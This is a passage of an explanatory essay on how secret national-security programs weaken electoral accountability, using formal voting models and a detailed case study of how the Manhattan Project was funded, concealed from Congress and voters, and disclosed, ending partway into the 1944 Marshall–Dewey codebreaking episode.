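# Electoral accountability and secret national-security technology programs

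## How elections hold officials to account, and what secrecy takes away

Electoral accountability is the power of voters to remove or keep officials because of what those officials did in office. It is the main control that ordinary citizens have over government in a representative democracy, since they rarely make policy themselves. Secret national-security technology programs can weaken this control. Governments have developed weapons and surveillance systems as classified information, which they restrict by formal order to people with a security clearance and a need to know. American executive agencies reported 23,421,098 classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time, according to the law scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010). Some programs have stayed classified through several elections, and voters kept or removed the officials in charge without knowing the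 programs existed.

The political scientist James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (2012, first published in 1999) defines accountability by two conditions. A is accountable to B if it is understood that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and if B can punish or reward A for how A does so. Secrecy leaves both conditions formally in place, since officials still owe a duty to the public and the public can still vote. The constitutional scholar Heidi Kitrosser calls this "formal" accountability. Steven Aftergood's review of her book, *Making Government Accountability Work* (2015), explains that she contrasts it with "substantive" accountability, which also requires that people have repeated chances to discover information relevant to their votes. How much information they need depends on what they are using the election for.

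### Sanctioning and selection

Sanctioning means voting an official out for past conduct, so that the prospect of removal deters such conduct. Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) presents an early mathematical model of this. In the model, a self-interested officeholder can draw extra income from the office, for instance as campaign contributions or promises of later employment from contractors whom the government overpays. Because this income rises with public spending, an officeholder who faces no election spends more than constituents want. The threat of losing the next election moves spending closer to what the public would choose. Barro concluded that it does so only partly, even when many rivals want the job, and that its strength depends on factors such as the official salary and how often elections are held. Voters in this model care about public spending and taxes,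 and they can see both.

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), John Ferejohn dropped the assumption that voters see so much. In his model, an official learns each term how favourable circumstances are and then chooses how hard to work. The voter sees only the product of the two, and so cannot tell a lazy official with good luck from a diligent one with bad luck. But the voter can set a target, re-elect any official whose results reach it, and replace the rest. Judging incumbents by past results rather than promises is called retrospective voting.

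Suppose, for example, that luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that keeping the office is worth 0.4 units of effort to the official. The voter sets a target of 0.2. If luck is 0.8, the official needs 0.25 units of effort to reach the target, and makes that effort. If luck is 0.4, the official would need 0.5 units, which is more than the office is worth, so the official does nothing and accepts defeat. The official gives up whenever luck is below 0.5. A higher target would get more out of officials when luck is good, but they would give up more often.

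Ferejohn thought that the voter should hold the target constant from term to term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in his derivation. The voter does better by growing more lenient over time, because officials work harder now if they expect easier terms later. Under this approach, if all levels of luck are equally likely, an incumbent's chance of re-election rises from one half toward about 68 percent. The correction does not change the voter's information problem as Ferejohn described it, or his remark that the larger the officials' advantage in information, the more they can take for themselves.

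In Ferejohn's model, voters can control officials without observing what they do, because voters feel the results, as people feel a recession or a war. Secret programs may not meet this condition. A warhead that nobody fires, or a surveillance system whose successes and failures stay secret, may change nothing that a voter can feel before the next election. A citizen who did notice some effect, such as a higher tax bill, could not trace it to a program with no public record.

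Voters can also use an election to select the better candidate for the future, rather than to reward or punish past performance. Ferejohn set selection aside by assuming that all politicians are alike. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) instead model some politicians as "good" types who always exert effort and others as opportunists who may shirk. Voters watch performance and decide whom to replace. When conditions favour incentives, sustained effort is possible, but so is some long-run shirking. When they do not, elections never fully discipline the opportunists, and voters rely on selecting good types instead. Both incentives and selection start with voters observing how the incumbent performed.

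To pass judgment on a particular program, voters need four pieces of information, and they need them before polling day.

| What voters must know | Why sanctioning needs it | Why selection needs it |
|---|---|---|
| That someone made a decision | There is otherwise no act to punish or reward | A telling piece of conduct is otherwise missing from the candidate's record |
| Who made it | The penalty has to fall on a person or party on the ballot | Evidence of good or bad judgment has to attach to the right person |
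| What it cost | A good result may still have been a bad bargain | The price in money, risk or liberty shows what the official was willing to trade |
| How it turned out | Results are the grounds for the penalty | Results are evidence of competence, though luck blurs it |

Selection also requires voters to compare the incumbent with the challenger. A challenger who has never heard of a program cannot say what he or she would do about it, so even voters who have guessed what the incumbent is doing may not know how the challenger would differ.

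### When the threat of losing office deters

A few lines of arithmetic show how much of the sanctioning threat depends on exposure. Suppose an official would gain G from some hidden act, and values re-election at V. There is a chance q that the act comes out before the vote. If it does, the official's probability of re-election falls by r. The expected loss is then q × r × V, and the threat deters the official only if

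q × r × V > G.

Suppose re-election is worth 100 to an official, the gain from the act is 5, and exposure would lower the probability of re-election by 0.2. If exposure is certain, the official expects to lose 1 × 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than the gain, and refrains. If the chance of exposure is only 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, which is less than the gain, and the official goes ahead. Voters would react to exposure just as strongly in both cases. With these values, the official goes ahead whenever the chance of exposure, q, is below 0.25.

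The official partly controls q, which makes the threat weaker than the formula alone suggests. If each person who knows of the act independently has a 1 percent chance of talking before the election, the chance that at least one of 22 people talks is about 20 percent. It passes 25 percent with 29 people and reaches about 63 percent with 100. Real insiders do not leak independently, but a larger circle still makes a leak more likely, and Pozen likewise argues that a smaller circle means fewer opportunities for leaks. An official who briefs 20 people when 40 had some claim to know therefore lowers q as well as protecting the program from foreign spies. Timing also matters, because exposure a month after the vote does not raise q, however thorough it is.

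Officials can also practice selective disclosure, releasing the parts of a secret that help them and keeping the rest hidden. In *Creaky Leviathan*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) gives an example from 2012, a US election year, when unnamed officials gave the press details of the covert drone program. Senator John McCain accused the administration of leaking on purpose to make President Obama look tough for the election, and Sagar thinks the White House was probably the source. In the inequality, r is negative for a flattering disclosure because exposure raises the chance of re-election, so the official would like q to be 1. Voters then get information that the incumbent has selected.

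V is zero for an official who cannot or will not run again, and Barro and Ferejohn both recognized the problem this creates in a last term. Ferejohn gets around it by treating parties as the competitors, since a party outlives any one leader and has its own reasons to keep that leader in line. G need not be corrupt, because the inequality measures the strength of the electoral threat, not whether the act was wrong. An official who sincerely believes that a weapon will save the country may value G far above anything an election could take away. No likely penalty would deter such a person, and if the belief is sound, voters might not want one to.

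### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen distinguishes between shallow state secrets, which the public knows are being kept, and deep ones, which the public does not know exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had earlier drawn the same distinction for private disputes. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if people know that an agency is withholding them but have not seen what they show, and a deep secret if people have no idea that the agency holds any such evidence.

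Most state secrets lie somewhere between these poles, known to some people but not others. Pozen measures depth by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they learn it. His running example is an imaginary CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House aides know, their small number protects the secret, as do their shared training and habit of silence. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers barely changes the number but may change the outcome, because their job is to enforce the law and assassination is illegal. Depth also depends on how one describes the secret. In the Second World War, everyone expected the American government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside the program could have expected an atomic bomb, so the program was a deep secret only if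 described specifically as building an atomic bomb.

*What is Deep Secrecy* (Unredacted, 2010) points out that it is hard to request information under the US Freedom of Information Act without knowing that the information exists. Voters have the same problem and less time to look into it. When a secret is shallow, people know that something is being withheld. A reporter can ask a candidate about it, an opponent can criticize the candidate's silence, and voters can punish that silence even if they never learn the secret. A deep secret prevents this because nobody notices that the official has declined to answer.

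The legal scholar Condon draws attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal acts by the government. People can know that a program exists and be quite wrong about what it does. In many other cases, some members of the legislature know about a program and the public does not. Pozen reasonably counts such a secret as less deep, because more kinds of officials can object to it, but voters still can't take it into account when they vote.

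### Policies that publicity would defeat

Publishing more is not a simple remedy, because some policies that citizens might well approve cannot be carried out in public. Yet citizens cannot approve what they have not heard about. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes him as saying that for these policies "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Chinen gives the example of the American codebreakers who were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If they had told the public what they knew and how, Japan could have changed its codes and cut off the information. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) adds cases from ordinary government, such as a planned currency devaluation or the placing of undercover police.

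Thompson's answer is what he calls second-order publicity, in which citizens debate which kinds of secret officials may keep, since they cannot debate each secret. In the United States, for example, the executive order that sets the rules of classification is public. Pozen describes the resulting bargain as a sequence in which the people openly decide what sorts of transparency to give up, officials act in secret within those limits, and the people judge what was done when the facts come out. This builds on Immanuel Kant's test that a principle of action is unjust if it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test applies to the principle behind an action, not to the action itself, so it can allow actual secrecy. For example, the public can accept a rule that police informers stay anonymous without seeing their names.

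The public's agreement to rules about secrecy is a weak justification for secrets that nobody imagined when they agreed. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government would keep military secrets, but they had no reason to suspect that it was conducting radiation experiments on human subjects, an example that Pozen takes from Thompson's earlier work with Amy Gutmann. Their acceptance of military secrecy in general is weak evidence that they accepted something so far outside what they thought it covered. An official who keeps a deep secret may reply that the public would have consented if asked. Pozen responds, rightly, it seems, that the official has little basis for this belief, having avoided telling the people on whom it could have been tested.

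Some defenders of secrecy appeal to necessity instead of consent. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the deep secrecy of the wartime atomic program because he considers self-preservation the most basic business of a democratic government. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska objects that an exception for grave threats has no stable threshold, because each new threat is a reason to lower it. She accepts that citizens may look back on a secret act, all things considered, without regret, which she calls vindication, but she denies that this gives officials any authority in advance. Voters could in principle give such a verdict in an election if the facts emerge while the responsible officials, or at least their party, are still on the ballot.

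Voters may not be able to judge secret programs competently. In a reply to a later article by Pozen about leaks, Sagar argues that the secrecy of intelligence work often prevents a full accounting of the harm leaks cause, so outsiders are poorly placed to weigh up the whole system of secrecy and disclosure. Voters face a similar problem with the secrets themselves. To tell justified secrecy from abuse, they have to know what damage disclosure would have done. But the officials who assert that damage hold the evidence for it, and an honest official will decline to release it in much the same words as a dishonest one. A leak does not settle the matter, since it may reveal the program without the reasons for it.

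Sagar's doubt is serious, but it doesn't apply equally to everything voters might want to judge. They don't always need to know what an enemy would have done with a program's details to know whether the program was lawful or what it cost. Sagar also thinks people can still get clearer about whether particular outcomes are tolerable. For the harder cases, Chinen offers something close to a rule. Citizens and their representatives may put hard questions to anyone who pleads secrecy, and heavily discount the plea when the answers are poor, because the need to protect intelligence sources and methods varies a good deal. Some methods are already widely known, and some intelligence matters little to policy. This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who plead secrecy, but it works only for shallow secrets, because someone has to know about the plea to question it.

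### Would voters have known anyway?

A sceptic may think that this asks too much of voters, with or without secrecy. Most people know little even about policies that governments conduct in the open, and foreign and military affairs interest them less than prices or schools. They elect representatives to study such things for them. Chinen concedes much of this, saying that in a large modern state the link between citizen and leader is so tenuous that the average person has very limited ability to take part in important decisions or meaningfully consent to them. The sceptic concludes that secrecy takes nothing from voters who would not have studied the information anyway.

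But uninformed voters pick up cues from people who have a motive to pay attention, above all rival politicians and the press. Pozen notes that Congress is hard to keep quiet because it contains more than one party, and each gains by exposing what the other has done wrong. A voter who has never read a defence budget can still learn from an opposition candidate that a weapon is late and over cost. Rivals and reporters can pass on only what they know, however. Secrecy keeps information from the few who would have been watching, which leaves the inattentive majority with nobody to take cues from. If the government has briefed its rivals in confidence, they cannot tell voters what they know.

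Voters who leave oversight of secret programs to a committee of legislators face a similar problem. When those legislators come up for re-election, voters will want to tell the good overseers from the bad, but a member who asked hard questions in closed briefings has the same public record as one who paid no attention.

The sceptic has a stronger case about r, the electoral penalty for exposure. If re-election is worth 100 to the official and the gain is 5, even certain exposure deters only when r is above 0.05. The true value may be lower if most voters who learned of a secret program would not care, or would forgive it because their own party ran it. In that case, publishing everything would not change the official's decision. Democratic theory cannot determine r, so it has to be estimated from experiments on voters and from elections held after a secret came out.

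## The Manhattan Project, Congress and the voters, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). It stayed secret through two national elections, the congressional midterm of November 1942 and the presidential election of November 1944. In August 1945 American planes dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Japan surrendered, and the government published an account of the project. Voters then had a dramatic result to judge, so if elections can control secret programs after the fact, they should have been able to control this one.

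### Where the money came from

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein warning that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, a short history for the Department of Energy, describes Roosevelt as noncommittal at first and concerned about finding the funds. The first federal money went to small research projects. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, to find out what a bomb would cost, and indicated that he would find the money. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's published account, the estimate for the next stage of work at a policy meeting that December, with the Budget Bureau present, was only $4 million to $5 million.

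A year later the sums were much larger. In the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), Bush estimated that the whole program would cost about $400 million. The Army's chief of engineers had already made $85 million available from construction funds. Bush's committee recommended letting the engineers sign contracts for more money than they had and asking Congress for at least another $315 million early in 1943. The government would therefore commit itself to the plants before Congress voted the money.

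According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, the engineers' budget was enough while the project was fairly modest. By early 1944, however, the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning in July, and they concluded that they could not get that much without telling some members of Congress why. The money went into the Army's appropriations bill under the heading "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the bill, discusses it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, which gives the amount as $800 million. The $600 million figure was the leaders' minimum estimate.

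Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no discussion of the "Expediting Production" item. One senator objected to another provision that he thought had little to do with military spending. The hearing report records arguments over cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff, but nobody asked about "Expediting Production", which sounded like a routine wartime expense. A voter who looked up how a representative had voted on the bill would have learned nothing about the bomb, and most representatives did not know about it either.

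### Whom officials told

Roosevelt directed his officials to brief the leaders of both parties in each chamber. On 18 February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, met Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson gave the cost so far and the expected further cost, Bush described the likely power of the weapon, and Marshall explained its place in the strategy for winning the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Edmondson found that one senator learned of the meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to tell even his staff where he was going.

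Sources differ on whether seven or eight legislators knew about the project, and Statecraft's interview contains both numbers. The documents support seven, about 1.3 percent of the 531 members of Congress. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945), the Army general in charge of the project, named the members whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to inform. His list matches the two briefings exactly, and he had little reason to get it wrong because he was writing to Stimson, who had led both.

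Three of the seven, Martin, White and Bridges, were Republicans. Including them gave the opposition some check on the project, since any of them could have objected privately, but it also meant that the Republicans best placed to criticize the spending had promised to keep quiet about it. Rayburn later told a historian that he once saw one of the informed members talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write the story, and the reporter did not write it.

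Other members came across the project on their own. Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in 1943 he began asking about the Hanford plant near Pasco, Washington, where the project was to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned him on 17 June and called the plant part of a very important secret development. Truman replied that if Stimson thought it was all right, "that's all I need to know", according to *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (HISTORY.com, 2009). Truman had no safe way to check Stimson's claim, and his deference is easy to understand in wartime, but Stimson could have given the same answer about a plant that was merely wasteful.

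Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He travelled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and he became suspicious of Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. Officials talked him out of a visit in late 1943. In February 1945 the War Department needed more money for the project, and Engel wanted to know what it was for. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the dispute in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). On 24 February he and Groves met Engel in the office of John Taber, another Republican on the committee. Engel said he had a duty to inquire into public spending and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the funds the following Wednesday.

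Patterson proposed to satisfy Engel "for the time being" with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and industrial plant. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, a 1965 interview from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled that Engel had threatened a floor speech about waste, and that he and Stimson spent an afternoon working out a reply. Stimson and Taber eventually persuaded Engel to drop his objection in return for a visit. Engel had no more right to information than hundreds of other members, but he was willing to speak in public, which the department could not risk.

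In May 1945, with the consent of Truman, now president, Groves and his district engineer took Engel and four other members of the Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge for two days. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the five returned convinced that the money had been well spent. Their conclusion is hard to weigh because Rayburn had helped to choose the visitors and the people responsible for the spending guided them. Edmondson could find no record of what Engel himself thought.

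| Date | Members | What officials told or showed them |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | Truman | That the Pasco plant belonged to a secret development |
| February 1944 | Rayburn, McCormack, Martin | The bomb, its likely power and its cost |
| June 1944 | Barkley, White, Thomas, Bridges | The same |
| Early February 1945 | House Deficiencies Subcommittee | That a most secret project had cost $1.2 billion and needed more |
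| 24 February 1945 | Taber, Wigglesworth, Engel | A general outline, without the project's nature |
| May 1945 | Cannon, Mahon, Snyder, Engel, Taber | The Oak Ridge plants |

The accounts conflict on how much ordinary members of Congress knew. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's history, congressional leaders kept the vast majority ignorant of the project during 1944. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had testified about it off the record and had mentioned it "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations in secret sessions. He also wrote that members, who had heard from constituents about a huge and mysterious employer, talked a lot in private and were growing impatient that they could find out nothing officially.

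Both accounts can be true if knowing about the project is distinguished from knowing about the bomb. Patterson's memorandum does not suggest that anyone in those sessions said what the plants were for. He wrote that he had declined to answer several of the subcommittee's questions and had told Engel's group that he did not know the nature of the project himself. His description of the closed sessions may favour the department, which would have wanted to show that it had dealt honestly with Congress, and there is no transcript to check it against because the testimony was off the record. But he was writing privately to Stimson, who already knew much of the story, and he reported members' anger as well as their cooperation. So seven legislators knew about the bomb, a larger but unknown number knew of an expensive secret, and the rest had only rumours and a budget heading. In Pozen's terms,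 the project was a shallow secret in Congress, and the bomb was a deep secret within it.

### The elections of 1942 and 1944

The Army had barely begun work on the bomb when Americans voted on 3 November 1942. It had taken on the construction in June, put Groves in charge in September, and was acquiring land in Tennessee that autumn. The larger commitment came just after the vote. A committee of industrial engineers, formed on 18 November, advised starting work at once on a full-scale plant to separate uranium, and Bush sent his $400 million plan to Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson and Marshall on 15 December. There is no sign that the election affected this timing, but nobody elected that year had campaigned on the bomb.

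Bush also estimated in his report that regular bomb production had an extremely small chance of starting before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Readers could see that the 1944 presidential election would probably come too early for voters to judge the project by its results, even if they had known what to look for.

By that election, on 7 November 1944, most of the plants had been built and the project had probably spent about $1 billion. Five of the seven informed legislators, the three House leaders along with Barkley and Thomas, were on the ballot, and all five won. Their constituents could not reward them for checking that the money was well managed or punish them for helping to hide it.

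The postwar control of atomic weapons, a question on which candidates might well have differed, also came up in private less than seven weeks before the 1944 election. On 22 September Roosevelt called Bush to the White House for a discussion with Admiral William Leahy and Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded that Justice Felix Frankfurter had come to the president worried about how the government would handle the secret project after the war. The Republican nominee, Thomas Dewey, learned during the campaign of a different secret, the breaking of Japanese codes.

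The secret also affected the choice of vice president. Wallace had known about atomic research since 1941. The Democrats replaced him on the 1944 ticket with Truman, whom Stimson had turned away the year before and whom Roosevelt never told. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Truman received a full account on 25 April. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) expected the weapon to be ready within four months. Voters had thus elected a vice president with no preparation for what may have been the hardest decision of the presidency, and they could not have known that the preparation mattered.

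### Fifteen hundred leaks and no exposure

With so many people involved, exposure before November 1944 should have been likely. If each of 120,000 people independently had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving away the secret, the chance that at least one would do so is about 70 percent. People did talk, and from September 1943 security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and took corrective action in over 1,200, according to the declassified project history described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood 2014). Most cases seem to have been careless. Several Protestant ministers in the South, for example, preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium 235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

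The calculation fails because it assumes that every worker knew the secret. Groves allowed people to know only what they needed for their jobs. Most employees knew only about the work at their own site, and many did not know what their plant made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. The project also split orders for materials among several suppliers so that nobody could infer the purpose from the quantities. Someone who wanted to expose the project could usually have revealed only a small part of it.

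The press helped keep people from piecing the project together. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, uranium or several other elements. The arrangement was voluntary and sometimes failed. Late that year a Washington Post columnist announced that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state. Tennessee newspapers also quoted an official as saying that the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The censors had both stories withdrawn before they spread far. Papers near the sites could print some local news, such as the court cases over land at Hanford, because complete silence would have attracted attention. People living near the plants therefore knew that the government was hiding something large, although few could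 have guessed what.

By the 1944 election, Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about the bomb program, while American voters had no way of discussing it. Counterintelligence agents knew by February 1943 that Soviet officials were obtaining information about the project's laboratory in Berkeley. Groves reported that the Soviet government had shown strong interest in the work since early 1943. From June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a substantial part of the bomb's technical secrets. As far as officials could tell, secrecy did serve its main wartime purpose, since they found no German or Japanese espionage against the project.

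### Officials prepare for an investigation

Some officials expected to answer for the project eventually. James Byrnes directed the Office of War Mobilization, which oversaw the project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. On 3 March 1945 he warned Roosevelt in a memorandum that spending was approaching $2 billion without any assurance yet of a bomb. He wrote that congressional committees had cooperated in secret hearings and might continue to do so during the war, but that a failure would bring a severe investigation afterwards. He suggested that scientists from outside the project review it. On 10 April, Groves and Stimson visited Oak Ridge to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen".

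Byrnes's warning is good evidence that at least one senior official cared about how the project would later be judged. He gave it after most of the money had been spent, and it concerned waste. He did not suggest that voters might object to secrecy itself, or to a bomb that worked. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, he expected the penalty for exposure, r, to be large if the project failed. If it succeeded, r might well be negative, as with a flattering leak.

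This gave officials a reason to produce a visible success. *Nuclear Targeting*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, contains the strong form of this argument, that the government had to use the bomb to justify its immense cost. The institute points out that by early December 1944 American intelligence was certain that Germany had no effective bomb project. Fear of a German bomb had been a main reason for starting the work, which continued anyway. Byrnes's memorandum fits the argument, but it does not show that worry about Congress influenced the decision to bomb. Officials had another reason that would probably have been enough. The war with Japan was still going on, and Groves said in April 1945 that the weapon's purpose was to win the war faster and save American lives.

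### The news of August 1945 and the 1946 midterm

Officials prepared the announcement along with the attack. In late July Stimson cabled Truman at the Potsdam conference that the president's statement had to be ready by 1 August. Stimson had revised the draft to reflect the successful test in New Mexico and some British suggestions. On 6 August the White House announced the bombing of Hiroshima and disclosed that the country had spent $2 billion on the weapon. Smyth's report followed within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki. *The Manhattan Project and public communication* (2026) praises it as a tidy account of all the essentials, including how the government had organized and managed the work.

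This disclosure was unusually fast and full for a secret program, but it was selective. The officials who had run the project decided what the public would learn about it, and Smyth left out the engineering of the bomb, including the implosion method used at Nagasaki. There were good reasons to keep this from other governments. Readers could learn that the project existed, who had managed it and roughly what it had cost. They learned less about the arguments inside the government. For example, by early 1945 small groups of scientists in Chicago had begun to raise doubts about using the weapon, according to the U.S. Army's history.

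Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved. In a Fortune survey that autumn, which offered more choices, about 54 percent thought the United States had been right to use two bombs as it did, and another 23 percent wished it had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender. About 14 percent would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and fewer than 5 percent would not have used the bomb at all.

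These polls measured opinion about the use of a weapon that most people associated with the end of the war. They are weak evidence of whether Americans minded that Congress had paid for it unknowingly, or of what they would have thought about spending the same $2 billion in 1943, when nobody could promise a result. Still, with approval this high, it is hard to imagine that many people wanted to punish anyone for the project.

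In November 1946 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress. Voters were angry about prices, meat shortages and strikes, and the secrecy of the Manhattan Project was not a significant issue. The election also gave voters a poor way to judge that secrecy. Roosevelt was dead, Stimson had retired, and Truman was not on the ballot. A vote to punish the Democrats for hiding the project would have helped Republicans who had also hidden it, including Martin, who became Speaker of the House after the election, and White, who became Senate majority leader. We therefore cannot estimate r from the 1946 result, because voters who approved had no reason to impose a penalty, and neither party had opposed the project and could offer an alternative to those who disapproved.

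### A public law for a secret program

Congress did debate postwar atomic policy openly. On 3 October 1945 Truman called for speedy passage of the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. Groves and Bush testified for it. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* reports that many scientists at the Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge complained about the bill. According to Time magazine, they objected to, among other things, its emphasis on secrecy, which they thought reflected an Army view of the atom as primarily a weapon. These scientists had kept the secret during the war, but once it was out they could tell legislators and the press what they thought of the policy, and they had the standing to be heard.

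The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) opened hearings in November 1945 under Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored a rival bill that gave control of atomic energy to civilians. In April 1946 the committee heavily amended the bill, giving the military a formal liaison committee and introducing "restricted data", a legal category for atomic information. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data, calls this category draconian. Truman signed the bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

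Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, restricted data covered information about making and using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. This information was secret from the moment it was created until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. This reversed the usual procedure, in which an official has to decide to classify a document. The act also created a joint committee of Congress, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep the committee fully informed.

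The act improved accountability by replacing a presidential instruction and a vague budget heading with a named agency, a statute and a standing committee. Voters could now ask candidates whether civilians or soldiers should control the bomb. This comes close to Thompson's second-order publicity, or public debate about kinds of secrets. But the debate took place after the program existed, with most of the technical facts still secret, and voters could not learn even how many bombs the country had. The deep secret had become a shallow one, so people could object to the secrecy, as they could not have in 1944, but they had to leave the secrets themselves to eighteen legislators and the executive.

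### Could voters judge by the result?

Ferejohn's model, in which voters judge officials by results alone, gives some support to the view that voters could hold officials accountable for the secret project. In 1945 Americans learned within days that the bomb worked, what it had cost and that Japan had surrendered. Byrnes had worried beforehand that the project might fail, as officials in the model should. Schoenfeld, who defends the project's secrecy, could add that publicity in 1943 might have given Germany useful information without telling voters anything they needed for their own protection.

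However, one success is limited evidence about the quality of the decision. Bush's 1942 report shows how uncertain the project was. In six months, the estimate of the material needed for an efficient bomb had risen from 5–10 kilograms to 25, and Bush conceded that nobody could yet be sure that either uranium or plutonium would explode. Suppose that half of all officials choose secret projects well and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half choose recklessly and succeed 30 percent of the time. After one success, the chance that the official chose well is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 73 percent. Voters who saw only the explosion could not tell which kind of official they had. The estimates and the arguments for the gamble would have helped them judge, but those were in the secret reports.

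The published cost of $2 billion also left out the risk of accidents and injuries. Bush's committee wanted the government to protect its contractors against claims for damage, partly because it thought a plant accident might, though this was very unlikely, destroy all life over a large area. It also expected that people might bring claims many years after an injury, when the contractors would find them hard to disprove. People who lived near the plants in 1944 had an obvious interest in these risks, but they could not judge how large the risks were from the published cost or the bomb's success.

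A more serious difficulty is that the November 1946 election came too late for voters to decide whether to build the bomb, whether to continue once the German threat had gone, or whether to use it on a city. They could influence only what the country did with atomic energy afterward. A later election can still control such decisions if officials fear it beforehand. Here officials had reason to fear one only if the project failed, so the prospect of one did not encourage them to consider a demonstration or an earlier public debate. It was also unclear whom to hold responsible for the bombing. Stimson approved the July 1945 order to the air force, which allowed it to use further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman publicly accepted responsibility but never signed an order to drop one.

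In *Washington Cover-Up* (1962), the journalist Clark Mollenhoff argued that no administration should be able to hide its crimes and errors until a public barred from the facts decides to vote it out. The Manhattan Project doesn't fit his argument well, because most Americans regarded it as a triumph and the government disclosed a lot of it quickly. But the disclosure came quickly because the bomb had been used, and there was little point in pretending that a weapon that had destroyed a city did not exist. If Japan had surrendered in June 1945, voters would have had to judge a project that had spent nearly $2 billion on an untested bomb, and the officials who had spent the money would have had far more choice about when to explain it.

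## Secret programs in presidential campaigns: 1944, 1960 and 1980

The atomic bomb played no part in the 1944 presidential campaign. Another wartime secret nearly became an issue, but an Army general persuaded the challenger not to use it. In 1960 the president had secret photographs that cast doubt on the challenger's main charge about defence, but he did not publish them. In 1980 an administration that its opponents called weak on defence revealed a secret aircraft program less than eleven weeks before the vote.

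### Marshall's letters to Dewey

By 1944 the Army had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for about four years. Its codebreakers had worked out the design of the Japanese cipher machine and built a copy. They called the decrypted messages MAGIC. Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York, was running against Roosevelt, whose opponents blamed him for the surprise at Pearl Harbor. According to CIA's *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*, a history of General Marshall's dealings with intelligence, Navy Secretary James Forrestal warned the White House that September about Dewey's plans. Forrestal had heard that an Army officer had told Dewey's staff that the administration knew of the attack in advance, and that Dewey's first major speech would be about it.

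Any evidence for the charge was in the intercepts, and Japan was still using the same codes. Marshall decided to write to Dewey without telling Roosevelt, because he did not want to appear to be silencing a political opponent on the president's behalf. Colonel Carter Clarke, in civilian clothes, took the first letter to Dewey in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The letter is dated 25 September 1944 and is available from the NSA. In it, Marshall asked Dewey either to promise to tell nobody what followed or to stop reading and hand the letter back.

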